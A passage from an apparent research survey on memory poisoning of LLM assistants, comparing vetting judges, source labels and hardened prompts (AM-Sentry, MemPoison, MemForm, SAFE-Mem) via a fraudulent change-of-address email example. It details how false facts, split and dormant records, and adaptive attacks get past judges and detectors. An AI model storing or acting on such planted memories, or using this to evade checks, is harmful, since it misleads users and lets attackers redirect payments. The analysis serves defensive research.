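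The software therefore has to record the source before extraction finishes, and the judge has to take it into account. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured both problems with models that approve or refuse an agent's actions. Each request came with a note claiming that someone had authorised it. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the risky actions when the note marked this claim as unverified, and 98% when it did not. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 5% and 60%. Models that compressed such notes for memory lost the unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, with no attacker involved.

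Some of the models Hu tested ignored the marking. Mistral-7B approved every risky action with or without it. An instruction to reject unverified authorisation fixed the problem for some models, but others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. The label's wording mattered too. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of actions when the note described the authorisation only as reported by the requester, against 16% in the same test when the note described it as "unverified". So a label like "from an email" may be less effective than one stating that nobody has confirmed the claim.

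Even a judge that scores the source correctly can give it too little weight. Torres and colleagues designed a defence called AM-Sentry, in which a judge scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on four points and ordinary code combines the scores. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, the code computes

$$\text{risk} = \text{type} \times (1 - \text{origin}), \qquad \text{usefulness} = 0.6 \times \text{utility} + 0.4 \times \text{trust}$$

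and admits the candidate if risk is below 0.6 and usefulness above 0.4. The scoring guide gives instructions a type score of 1.0 but contact information only 0.1, and gives an untrusted email an origin score of 0.2. The Harlow address therefore has a risk of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Even from a completely unknown source, contact information could not score above 0.1. If the judge considers a client's address essential, usefulness is at least 0.6 with no trust in the sender at all, and the false address gets in. If it considers the address only moderately useful, usefulness falls to 0.3 and the low trust keeps the address out. The formula is built to catch commands from strangers, and the Harlow email contains none.

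AM-Sentry's strictest level has a better chance. It rejects a candidate outright if the judge gives it a poor score for vulnerability, which includes whether the content could redirect communications. This works if the judge correctly identifies what the address is for.

Showing the judge the original email would reveal the unfamiliar sender, but it would also let the attacker address instructions to the judge. At its strictest level, AM-Sentry adds a second judge that checks for signs that an injection has taken over the first. The second judge receives the first one's scores and the details of the source, but not the candidate's text. It can detect that very favorable scores do not fit an unknown sender. It has much less evidence to use if the scores are wrong but plausible.

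A descriptive payload can work without taking over the judge. In the email, the attacker can explain that Harlow has changed banks, apologise for the inconvenience and add a convincing signature, so a judge that reads more of the email also reads more of the attacker's case.

A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the candidate, a source label written by the mail software, and any stored memory that the candidate would affect. The candidate's wording still comes partly from the attacker, but the judge reads far less of the attacker's text and learns where the candidate came from, which the attacker would rather hide.

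### Does the judge only repeat the first decision?

A language model has already classified every candidate that reaches the judge as worth keeping. A second model, trained on much the same text and given the same sentence, will usually produce the same verdict. Kohli's results suggest that using a model from a different maker or rewording the prompt would change little. The paraphrasing model that Wang and colleagues tried did little to stop the MemPoison attack.

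This argument is strong against a judge that decides whether a memory is useful. The mildest level of AM-Sentry is such a judge, since it makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether the candidate might be useful later. In the Harlow case, the extraction model made no mistake by that standard, and a better model would keep the address with more confidence.

The argument is much weaker when the judge answers a different question, such as who said this and whether that person is allowed to change it. An unknown sender can tell the bookkeeper that Harlow has moved, but has no authority to change where she sends its invoices. Two models can agree completely about how useful the address is while one of them rejects it because the sender lacks that authority. The studies above measured correlations between models that answered the same question, so they don't show how often two models would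 fail together on different ones. But the judge needs different evidence to answer a different question, as the attempt by Xu and colleagues to infer authority from wording shows.

Ordinary software can answer part of this question better than a model can. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) sets each sentence's authority by the channel it arrives through. Anything in an outside document counts only as description, even if it imitates the user's style. A claim takes the lowest authority among the sentences that the extraction model had in view, and only an endorsement in the user's own words can raise it. An attacker who can't alter the record of channels therefore gains nothing from better wording or more copies. *PerMIT* (2026) likewise keeps summaries untrusted until someone endorses them, so summarising a web page does not make it the agent's own knowledge.

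Louck used a similar rule with Mem0, keeping the origin labels in a separate record that Mem0 could not rewrite. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the rule and in none of 96 runs with it, and the system authorised as many legitimate actions as before. The rule applies when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as paying an invoice. The false address can still enter memory, but the agent cannot rely on it for such an action without confirmation. The rule does not stop a false memory from affecting an ordinary answer.

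These results support asking the question about authority more than they support using a second language model to answer it. Software can supply the source and apply the rule, though a model may still be needed to recognise that a sentence changes a payment contact, or that a remark by the bookkeeper endorses the new address.

### Making one text serve two aims

Another argument for a judge is that it makes the attacker's text harder to write. The text must look useful enough for the extraction model to keep and harmless enough for the judge to admit. It must also survive rewriting, turn up in a later search and change what the assistant does. A text that does well at one of these may do badly at another.

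For a directive payload, the aim of getting past the judge conflicts with the aim of changing the assistant's behaviour. An instruction to copy every invoice to an outside address has to be explicit to work, which makes it easy to reject. Softening it into a suggestion may get it past the judge but leave it too weak to work.

The Harlow sentence faces no such conflict, because it is useful, reads as harmless and does its damage through one plain fact. Attackers can also combine aims that look separate. The MemPoison attack survived rewriting and matched later requests, and Lin and colleagues describe another attack, MemMorph, whose designers optimised its memories for both. An extra test of wording gives such an attacker one more thing to optimise.

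An attacker can't satisfy a rule about which channel a message comes through by changing the message's wording. To get the address past a rule like SAFE-Mem's, the attacker would have to break into Harlow's real email account, if the rule trusts it, or persuade the bookkeeper to confirm the change. Fraudsters already do both, but each takes more than writing a convincing message.

### Harm that no single addition reveals

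A judge that looks at one candidate memory at a time can miss harm spread over several. Gao and colleagues, who built the MemPoison benchmark, give an example with three messages. One says that a company has two deployment environments (places where its software runs), another says that the new one is faster, and the last gives the new one's web address, which belongs to the attacker. Together, the messages lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker. Gao and colleagues argue that a filter must either admit such plausible messages or block so much ordinary information that memory is no longer useful.

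They also describe memories that take effect only in a particular situation. Their example is a rule that the agent should send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside auditor's address. The rule has no effect for most of the month, so watching the agent just after storage would reveal nothing.

Both are real problems for a judge that looks for visible harm or contradictions, but the examples are less innocent than the argument requires. The web address in the last message is an unconfirmed change from someone who may not be authorized to make it. The rule about the report is an explicit instruction to send financial data outside the company. A judge that checked authority could reject either one when it arrived, without working out how it would cause harm. SAFE-Mem's guarantee does not depend on the number of entries, so splitting a claim across several wouldn't help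 an attacker get around it.

The problem remains when each piece comes from someone entitled to supply it, or when the pieces' only effect is to slant what the assistant remembers. Judging candidates together would help with some of these cases. *MemSentry* (2026) contrasts its own approach, which checks each memory operation before the system commits it, with MEMSHIELD, which looks for suspicious groups among the memories retrieved for a request. Splitting an attack also makes it harder to complete, because the system must retrieve all the pieces together. When Gao and colleagues tested defences that act as memories are written, 38.59% of split attacks got into memory but were never retrieved in full.

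Updates and deletions can bypass a judge. A judge placed between the two phases of Mem0's 2025 pipeline would have checked the Harlow address as a proposed addition, but not the update phase's later deletion of the true address. Mem0's add-only design prevents this, but it can still happen in assistants whose memory tools can edit and delete.

The judge should therefore review the whole operation: the change itself, the old text, the new text and the source. Formal definitions can have the same gap. Lin and colleagues treat unauthorised edits as a threat, but their condition for write authorisation applies only to entries present in memory, so it still holds after an entry is wrongly deleted. A judge also cannot recover a true fact that a misled extraction model never proposed, because it has nothing to review.

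### What each argument predicts

If a second judge mainly repeats the first decision, a judge that reads only the candidate memory and looks for useful ones should admit almost every false fact that reaches it, and switching to another company's model should make little difference. If the question and the evidence matter more than the choice of model, adding a reliable source label and a rule about who may change what should keep out many more false facts than switching models does. A judge with the rule but no label should either admit most attacks or reject a lot of legitimate information.

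The argument about two aims predicts that a check that judges wording will stop many commands but far fewer plain false facts. An attacker who learns how this check works should be able to get much of the blocked text past it by rewriting. Rewriting should hardly help against a check that relies on the channel.

Judges that look for visible harm should also do better against a single false record than against the same claim split into pieces or tied to a later situation. That gap should narrow when judges decide by the record's source. Changing the model, question or label should make no difference against a deletion that the judge never sees.

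## Tests of judges that vet memories before storage

In 2026, three research teams tested judges on poisoned memories. One judge prevented about 70% of the corrupted behaviour, and another prevented about 2%. The judges answered different questions and read different evidence, and the harm was much more obvious in the text of some attacks than others.

### A judge working alone

Gao and colleagues built the MemPoison benchmark from 1,227 cases. In each case, an agent receives some harmless background, then one or more attack messages, and later a task whose answer the attack could change. In 353 cases, the attacker plants a single harmful record, such as a claim that the company's production system has moved to an address the attacker owns. In another 253, the attacker splits the harm across several records, and in the remaining 621, the attacker plants a record that takes effect only in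 a particular situation. The attack text arrives in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent.

The team ran the cases on ten language models and measured how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. A program matched words to classify each answer as clean or corrupted, and it agreed with two human labellers on 98% of a sample. Without a defence, the agent gave the attacker's answer 62.55% of the time.

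The vetting judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It read the candidate memory, a label for the channel the text came through, and a shortened summary of what the store already held, but not the later task. It was told to decide whether the memory was safe, appropriate and useful, and to look for suspicious instructions, hidden changes to where things are sent, and tampering with passwords or addresses. Gao and colleagues set thresholds like the judge's on a separate set of harmless memories, aiming to keep 85% of them.

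The table shows how often agents gave the attacker's answer under several defences. Clean accuracy is the share of tasks they got right when there was no attack.

| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Split over records | Dormant record | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Vetting judge | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
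| Six judgements of altered copies | 28.13% | 9.24% | 31.35% | 37.55% | 93.20% |
| Consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Combined defence | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The judge cut corruption by 71%, which is a lot for a small model that sees one record at a time. But in this test no extraction model decided beforehand what was worth keeping, so the stores took in every message the judge let through. The result therefore describes how the judge handles attacks in general, whereas the two-check formula requires its pass rate for attacks that have already got past extraction. Gao and colleagues also ran the benchmark on Mem0 and MemGPT with those systems' own extraction, but without a judge.

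The gap may be smaller than it looks, because human reviewers had already done some of the filtering that the extraction model would otherwise do. They kept a case only if the attack text looked harmless and an agent might plausibly store it. Many of the cases they rejected were single records that were too blatant, so the judge's score did not come from catching obvious attacks.

The clean accuracy figures don't show whether a filter would accept genuine news, because none arrived through the channels that the attackers used. In the runs without an attack, the agent's memory received only the background, which has its own source label. A filter that rejected everything else would therefore have stopped every attack in this test with no loss of clean accuracy, but it would be useless in an office because it would also reject genuine news.

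Gao and colleagues recognize this problem and built a separate test in which the agent needs a legitimate update to answer correctly. With a control that rejects every memory, the agents answered 2.20% of the questions correctly. Gao and colleagues give no such figure for the judge, so its 93.81% result does not show that it would let through a client's real change of address.

### Dormant and split attacks

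Gao and colleagues conclude that filters that check memories before storage can stop openly harmful records but have a structural blind spot for split and dormant attacks.

The judge's results support only half of this. The judge reduced corruption by 73% for single-record attacks and by 75% for dormant ones. Many of the cases are variants of the same scenario, so the team also recalculated the results with each scenario family counting equally, and both reductions were then 80%. More dormant attacks than single-record attacks still succeed with the judge, but dormant attacks also succeed far more often without it.

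This makes sense, because the judge can read all of a dormant record, such as the rule about the month-end report, on the day it arrives. Its instructions were also to look for hidden changes to where things are sent.

Some other filters do have this blind spot. The consistency check, which looks for conflicts with existing memories, cut corruption by 89% for single records but only 64% for dormant ones, presumably because a rule about a new situation often contradicts no existing memory. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that detects injected instructions, cut corruption by 72% and 54%, respectively.

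Gao and colleagues also traced what happened to each attack. Dormant records got through and affected the answer in 47.16% of cases, against 25.79% for single records. Although this seems to support their claim more strongly, the audit can't show a weakness of the judge in particular, because it averages over all the write-time defences, good and bad. Even with no defence, dormant attacks succeed 1.7 times as often as single-record attacks, which accounts for most of the difference.

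The claim is better supported for split attacks, which the judge reduced by only 57%, its weakest result. The judge saw the pieces in order and could compare each with the summary of what was already stored, but the early pieces are harmless and the summary may have left them out.

A much simpler measure, *source weighting*, did better here. It lowers the rank of memories from less trusted channels when the agent searches its store, but rejects nothing. It reduced corruption from split attacks to 17.04% and barely affected corruption from other kinds of attack. The agents retrieved only three memories for each task, so moving one piece of a split attack down the list can be enough to break it. An agent that retrieves more memories would lose some of this protection. With no defence, split attacks succeeded much more often as the number of retrieved memories rose.

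### Checks that use no language model

The consistency check is a short formula. It compares a candidate with each trusted memory in the store and calculates

$$r = \min(1,\; 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)$$

where $a$ is the overlap in wording, $s$ indicates whether details such as email addresses or domains differ, and $u$ indicates whether the candidate uses words like "update" or "replace". It rejects the candidate if the highest $r$ exceeds 0.58.

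Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant has already stored Harlow's real address, and the false email announces that a new one replaces it. If $s$ and $u$ are both 1, the score is 0.55 before any overlap in wording, and an overlap of 7% is enough to reject the note. This is a better result than Mem0's old update phase would have given. But a real announcement from Harlow would get the same score, because the formula doesn't take the sender into account. The check is close to a ban on changing stored contact details. That explains why it does so well on single records, many of which overwrite something, and why its clean accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform in everyday use.

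The best result in the benchmark came from combining this check with a second formula that flags unusual wording and unfamiliar addresses, and with source weighting at retrieval. None of the three parts uses a language model, but together they reduced corruption to 10.70%, compared with 17.84% for the judge.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge because both formulas accept the background memories unchecked and treat them as trustworthy, so they start with a store known to be good. A real assistant that has read email for a year doesn't have such a store. Even so, the combination did better than any of its parts. Those parts look at conflicts with the store, unfamiliarity, and source, and checks that differ in this way should fail on different cases.

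Asking for more judgements of the same text did not have that effect. One defence, adapted from a method called SmoothLLM, made six slightly altered copies of each candidate and had a judge rate every copy. It rejected the candidate if most of the ratings were unsafe or if they disagreed too much. Overall it let through more corruption than the single judge, 28.13% against 17.84%, and about twice as much on dormant records. The two defences may have used differently worded questions, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it provides no evidence that running a judge several times makes it stronger.

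### Three policies on the same emails

The tests of AM-Sentry are closer to the Harlow case because the candidate memories came from emails and calendar invitations and passed through real memory systems. Torres and colleagues reused their GhostWriter attack, which got about 98% of its false facts stored when there was no defence, and tested three policies for a judge that vetted memories before storage.

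The most lenient policy asks the judge for a yes or no on whether the information might be useful later. The middle policy asks for four scores, on origin, trust, type and utility, and combines them with the formula under which a stranger's contact details can pass. The strictest has the judge fill in a seven-point checklist, with each score running from 0 (bad) to 1 (good):

- vulnerability, meaning whether the content could redirect communications, enable unauthorised actions or leak information
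- sensitivity, meaning whether it touches or overrides sensitive data
- trust in the source
- contradiction with other memories
- whether it informs or gives orders
- whether anyone could verify it
- whether it has a clear future use

Ordinary code then applies fixed rules. It rejects the candidate at once if the vulnerability score is below 0.6. Otherwise it computes

$$F = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{source}}{2} + 0.4 \times (\text{average of the last four})$$

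and rejects the candidate if $F$ is below 0.4. Anything that survives goes to the second judge, which checks the scores and source details for signs that an attacker has taken over the first.

Torres and colleagues used A-MAC, an existing method for deciding which memories to admit, as a baseline. It was designed to keep a memory store useful and has no security function, so it stops attacks only by chance. It admitted 84% of the descriptive payloads on average and never fewer than 54%.

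The lenient policy did no better with the three stronger models, admitting about 80% of the false facts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash. As expected when a judge checks only for usefulness, it mostly repeated the extraction model's decision. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rejected far more, but also rejected legitimate memories.

The middle policy helped a little. Admission fell to between 70% and 84% with Gemini, and to 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini. With DeepSeek it stayed about the same and sometimes rose. The policy's formula includes the source but gives it too little weight to make much difference.

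With the strictest policy, the three stronger models admitted 15% on average. Switching from the lenient policy to the strictest one changed admission by about 75 percentage points, compared with less than 20 for switching between these models under the lenient policy. This is the best evidence so far that the question a judge is asked matters more than the model, at least among models that can handle the question. It isn't proof, because the strictest policy also changes the scoring, the decision rule and the number of judges.

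Llama admitted 77% of the false facts under the same policy. Torres and colleagues say that it struggled with the more precise format. The design makes such a failure costly, as the Harlow email shows. Suppose the judge sees no danger in a new address and gives it a passing score for vulnerability. The source scores 0 and verifiability 0. Sensitivity might score 0.5, and the address contradicts nothing, gives no orders and has an obvious use, so the other three items score 1. Then

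$$F = 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.45$$

and the note passes. Complete distrust of the source can lower $F$ by at most 0.3. So nearly everything depends on the vulnerability score, and that depends on whether the model realises what someone could do with a changed address.

Most of the fall to 15% probably came from the checklist and its fixed rules. The descriptive emails did not try to take over the first judge, so the second may have had almost nothing to catch. The second judge appears only in the strictest policy, and Torres and colleagues report no test of it alone and no run of the checklist without it, so its effect can't be separated from the checklist's.

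The evidence is also narrow. Torres and colleagues wrote all sixteen scenarios themselves, chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and did not tailor the wording of their emails to the defence.

### An injection detector on the same payloads

Torres and colleagues also ran their payloads through two detectors of injected instructions. DataFilter, a Llama model trained for this purpose, caught none of them. PromptArmor, which in this test asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for an injection, caught 85% of the directive payloads but only 6% of the descriptive ones. The researchers noticed that the model tended to flag text written in authoritative language and usually missed the same request when it was phrased politely.

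In one of the paper's examples, two slightly different emails would lead the assistant to send the same documents to the same attacker. The directive version orders the assistant to copy an outside address on all correspondence about a client. The descriptive version introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records and asks the reader to keep her in the loop.

GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the three models that together admitted only 15% of the descriptive payloads under the strictest policy. So it could detect the danger in most of these emails when the checklist covered what the content could lead to, but missed it when asked whether the email contained an injection. In a sense its answer to the second question was correct, since a polite false statement hardly injects an instruction.

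Dash, Ge and colleagues found a smaller gap with PromptArmor, perhaps because some of their ordinary-looking attacks, such as invented success stories, were easier to spot than false facts.

### What the strictest policy did to usefulness

Torres and colleagues used their simulated week of emails and meetings to measure the judge's effect on ordinary work. They asked the assistants to recall facts and carry out tasks. Some of the facts, such as the date of a client demonstration, had changed during the week. This is a fairer test than the clean runs of the MemPoison benchmark, because the judge had to let genuine changes into memory.

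The stricter defences only slightly reduced the assistants' performance on A-Mem, the memory system that the paper discusses in most detail. A score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and the share of correct tool calls stayed about level. With GPT-5.4-mini, that share dropped under A-MAC and the lenient policy, then generally rose as the policies became stricter, which suggests that a judge of usefulness is not especially good at keeping useful memories. Performance with ExpeL fell more under stricter policies, and results with Llama were erratic.

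However, the paper's five sample messages all come from colleagues, and the checklist gives colleagues a high trust score. A legitimate message from a new supplier or a client's new accountant would look much more like the attack.

AM-Sentry also has a screen that checks memories again when the assistant retrieves them. With the judge and the screen both on, under the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the assistant's behaviour with each of the three stronger models. The figure was 20% with Llama, where the screen made up for much of what the judge had missed. The screen also left little difference between the lenient and middle policies.

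### When every record is true

A judge can also face attacks in which no single record is false. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, studied assistants that turn past experiences into general rules. In one example, a health check fails after a software release. The operator should restart the service if the release is an isolated trial that no customers use, and otherwise undo the release. The attacker wants the assistant to learn to always restart the service.

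MemForm has five ways to bring about this kind of change:

- **Content.** The attacker writes the finished rule into memory, without the condition about customers.
- **Evidence.** The attacker adds invented experiences, such as restarts that never took place.
- **Scope.** The experiences are real, but together they make an action that was right in one setting look right everywhere.
- **Selection.** The experiences are real and the full set is balanced, but the system keeps only a subset that favours restarting.
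- **Path.** The system keeps the same real experiences but processes them in a different order, with those that favour restarting at the end.

Pan and colleagues produced 1,016 cases of this sort. A language model read the experiences, wrote a rule of at most 120 words, and then used the rule to choose one of three actions. They counted an attack only on questions that the model got right both without memory and with an honestly formed memory.

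Their judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. It rated each record on how trustworthy it seemed, how well it fit the task and how suitable it was for long-term storage, and it looked for attempts to override instructions. It received up to four records per call, was told to assess each one separately, and had no independent information about where they came from. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with two of the models and, for the DeepSeek runs, how many of the records in the poisoned histories the judge rejected.

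| What the attacker changes | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no defence | With judge | Records rejected | Claude Sonnet 5, no defence | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 31.7% | 30.7% | 5.13% | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| Evidence | 66.2% | 65.3% | 1.29% | 19.1% | 20.4% |
| Scope | 70.4% | 69.5% | 3.74% | 46.9% | 48.7% |
| Selection | 68.9% | 68.2% | 2.43% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Path | 56.8% | 53.6% | 13.96% | 37.1% | 19.2% |

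The judge lowered the average success rate over the five from 58.8% to 57.5% with DeepSeek and from 35.2% to 32.3% with Claude. Apart from Claude's result for Path, the changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, and three of them are increases.

For Selection, the judge had no good reason to reject anything. In a typical case the pool holds nine real experiences and the system keeps four. Each of the four accurately describes a restart or some other action that worked, so the judge would be right to call it trustworthy. The assistant is misled because the other five are missing, and the judge cannot restore them by vetting the four. When Pan and colleagues let DeepSeek form its rule from the whole pool, it chose the right action on 96.2% of the questions, compared with 28.8% when it had only the attacker's selection.

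The same goes for Path, where the honest and poisoned histories contain identical records. A judge that rated each record by itself would reject the same share of both. This one rejected 13.96% of records in the poisoned order and 4.07% in the honest order, so its verdicts must have depended on something besides the record, perhaps the other records it read in the same call. That may also be how it helped Claude, since removing a record near the end can break the sequence. The same judge made little difference with DeepSeek.

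Changing how the system forms its rules works much better against Path. The usual procedure in these tests revised the rule after each experience. When the model instead read the whole sequence at once, Path's success rate dropped to zero for DeepSeek and 1.7% for Claude. When the procedure gave extra weight to recent experiences, the rate rose to 99.3% and 58.0%. A store that keeps every experience as a separate entry and never merges them was immune, because the agent retrieved the same entries whatever order they had arrived in. Mem0's add-only design should share some of this immunity, although an instruction to prefer the newest memory would presumably reduce it.

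Comparing records with one another helped against some attacks but not others. Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard, a defence that compares stored experiences when a question arrives and sets aside those that disagree with the rest. It cut the success rate of Path attacks to 21.4% with DeepSeek and 14.2% with Claude. It had no effect on Selection attacks, and with Claude it raised the success rate of Evidence attacks from 19.1% to 30.7%. In the Scope cases, it set aside 46.49% of the honest records but only 17.94% of the poisoned ones. The records an attacker selects tend to agree with one another more than honest records do.

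Selection and Path attacks require a lot of the attacker. Pan and colleagues showed that someone who controls only the timing of events could produce the same selections and orders if the system keeps the latest events or processes them as they arrive. But they assumed that the attacker has complete control over that timing and a ready supply of suitable events. The sender of the Harlow email controls the timing of only that one message.

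Content and Evidence attacks are more relevant to her because they do put false material in front of the judge. The judge still rejected almost none of it. A rule to restart a failing service reads like ordinary advice, and so does a report that a restart worked. Neither contains an outside address or a request for a password. As in the cases Louck describes, the judge could assess only the wording.

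Gao and colleagues' judge also ran on a small model, so model size probably doesn't explain why it did so much better. That judge had a source label, a summary of the store and a list of warning signs that matched many of the attacks in the benchmark. A reliable source label might have given Pan and colleagues' judge a reason to reject the invented experiences. The label would have made no difference to Selection or Path, because every record there comes from a real event.

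## Attackers who adapt to the check, and its cost in ordinary use

AM-Sentry's strictest policy admitted about 15% of false facts with the stronger models, but nobody had written those emails to get past it. An *adaptive attacker*, who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, can do better. If roughly one wording in seven gets past the judge, an attacker with a copy of the judge can test wordings until one passes and send only that one. The average block rate is then a poor guide to whether the judge will block the email sent to the bookkeeper. Copies may be easy to get, since Torres and colleagues plan to release their code and anyone can pay to use models like GPT-5.4-mini.

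A block rate measured on fixed attacks is still a rough upper limit on the protection against attackers who know the defence, because they can always send the same text as attackers who don't. It doesn't show how far below that limit the real protection is.

The tests of vetting judges don't show whether the judges withstand attackers who adapt to them. Torres and colleagues say they tested only attackers unaware of AM-Sentry and left adaptive ones to future work. Gao and colleagues fixed their test cases before the evaluation and ran every defence on the same set, so none of the attack text was adapted to the judge. The judge that Pan and colleagues tested stopped so few attacks that an attacker would have had little reason to adapt.

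The extraction step has already faced attackers who adapt, and Mem0 stored the MemPoison attack nearly every time.

### Hardened instructions and marked content

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for a judge in *Hidden in Memory*, where they tried to stop an assistant from saving memories planted in documents. A user shows the assistant a file, web page or email, and text hidden in it gets the assistant to store an invented fact about the user. The attacker can reuse the same instructions with many documents and many false memories. In the 500 test cases about the user's beliefs, preferences and personal details, six undefended models stored between 64% and nearly 100% of the false memories.

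These experiments used tool-based writing, so the defences had no separate judge. They changed what the writing model read:

- **Simple instructions** at the end of the system prompt tell the model to treat instructions in outside content as data, and not to update memory from such content unless the user confirms it.
- **Optimised instructions** pursue the same aim in wording that a program called GEPA refined. A language model reads records of the defence's failures and proposes revisions, and the program keeps the versions that do best.
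- **Marked content** puts labels around the document that identify it as untrusted, followed by a reminder not to form memories from it.
- **Marking with simple instructions** combines two of these.

To adapt the attack, the team repeated its automated search for attack text with the defence in place. The table shows injection rates for the same 500 cases, with the original attack first and the adapted attack second.

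| Model | Simple instructions | Optimised instructions | Marked content | Marking with simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
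| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The optimised instructions worked well against the original attack, whose highest success rate was 6.2%, on Kimi K2.6. The adapted attack raised that figure to 64.6%. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate rose from 0.4% to 25.2% in the paper's results table, although its text gives 21.8%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed at zero. The increases were smaller in another 200 cases, where the false memory concerned actions the assistant should take. Kimi's rate rose from 2.5% to 37.5% and DeepSeek's from zero to 4%.

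The results for Kimi show most clearly what a fixed test can miss. Optimised instructions and marked content seemed about equally good against the original attack, letting through 6.2% and 4.8% of the false memories, so a developer who tested only that attack would have had no reason to prefer marking. Against the adapted attack, optimised instructions let through nearly two-thirds of the false memories and marked content about 3%.

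Something similar had happened while the team was developing the optimised instructions. An early version handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly, but only 6 of 24 when the researchers switched to a stronger attack and a new set of cases. Further optimisation brought the score to 24 of 24, but the adapted attack then got past the resulting instructions on Kimi.

The success rates for the adapted attack probably still understate what a real attacker could achieve. In seven of the table's 24 combinations of model and defence, the adapted attack did worse than the original, and a real attacker would use whichever text worked better. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran their search against a smaller stand-in model, and an attacker who searched against the target itself might well do better. The zeros for Claude and Gemini therefore show that these attack texts failed, but they don't rule out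 others that would work. The zeros are still impressive, because both models stored most of the false memories when they had no defence.

The same few lines of simple instructions had very different effects depending on the model, stopping the original attack completely on Gemini but barely affecting GPT-5.4. Among the stronger models in the AM-Sentry tests, the choice of question mattered more than the choice of model, but this may not hold for every check.

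The optimised instructions contain a rule about authority that allows a memory write only when the user's own typed message asks for one. Rewording an attack doesn't change who typed it, so the rule should resist rewording as long as the source of the text is identified correctly. In these tests, the language model had to work out for itself which part of its input the user had typed, and the attack presumably succeeded when the model got this wrong. In SAFE-Mem, software records the channel, so the attacker has no such judgement to influence.

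It is unclear how much of this applies to a vetting judge. A judge that reads only the candidate memory gets much less of the attacker's text than these models did, and the attacker must also get past extraction. But every attack in these tests included an instruction to save something, so the tests didn't measure how well the defences would handle a plain false fact like the Harlow address.

Published defences against prompt injection have tended to weaken when researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Text can also manipulate the language model that judges it. Gao and colleagues cite a review of this problem, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

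### Scanning documents and reading activations

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to detect the attack directly, using a separate language model to scan each document before the assistant reads it. The scanner reports where any planted instructions begin and end, so that software can cut them out and pass on the rest. To test this, the team planted text in 900 documents using twenty fixed templates, half targeting memory and half general injections. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents, raised no false alarms on clean ones, and located the planted text correctly in about 96% to 98% of cases. The weakest scanner, a much smaller model from the same family, flagged between 68% and 86% of the poisoned documents.

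An *activation probe* is a small classifier that examines the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes for six open models on 125 development documents, with and without the attack. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the best probes that used a single layer of the model reached between 0.93 and 0.99. Moving the attack text elsewhere in the document made almost no difference.

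Of these defences, only the instructions and the marking have results against the adapted attack. The scanner's near-perfect score comes from templates that weren't adapted to evade it. The optimised instructions did almost as well before the attack changed, so there is little reason to think the scanner is more robust. A probe may be harder to fool by rewording, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes in its answer, but that is a guess until someone designs an attack to evade one.

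Like the injection detectors that Torres and colleagues tried, the scanner would have trouble with the Harlow email, which contains no planted instruction to find.

### What a check costs when nobody attacks

Nearly everything a vetting judge reads will be harmless, so its mistakes on harmless memories matter a great deal. To check whether their hardened instructions interfered with saving memories, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each of six models 70 direct requests to remember something, under both the simple and the optimised instructions. The models called the memory tool in 839 of 840 cases, and the saved text matched the request in 95% of those. In most of the mismatches, a model dropped details or, in a few cases with DeepSeek, invented a name.

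This test does not measure a larger drawback of the optimised instructions, which is that they forbid any memory the user has not asked for. They would have excluded nearly all of the entries in the studies of ChatGPT's saved memories. Some users might prefer that, but the product would be very different.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured ordinary use without any attacks. The study took five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark that comes with questions about what the speakers said, and fed the first 150 turns of each to Mem0. An assistant then answered 255 questions from the resulting memories. Bhowmik ran this three times without a defence and three times with each of the following:

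- **Sanitisation** blocks a turn that matches one of eight patterns typical of injected instructions.
- **A provenance check** blocks a turn that did not come from the user.
- **A turn screen** asks a language model whether each turn is suspicious, before extraction.
- **A retrieval filter** asks a language model whether to trust each memory that the system retrieves for a question.
- **The stack** uses all four.

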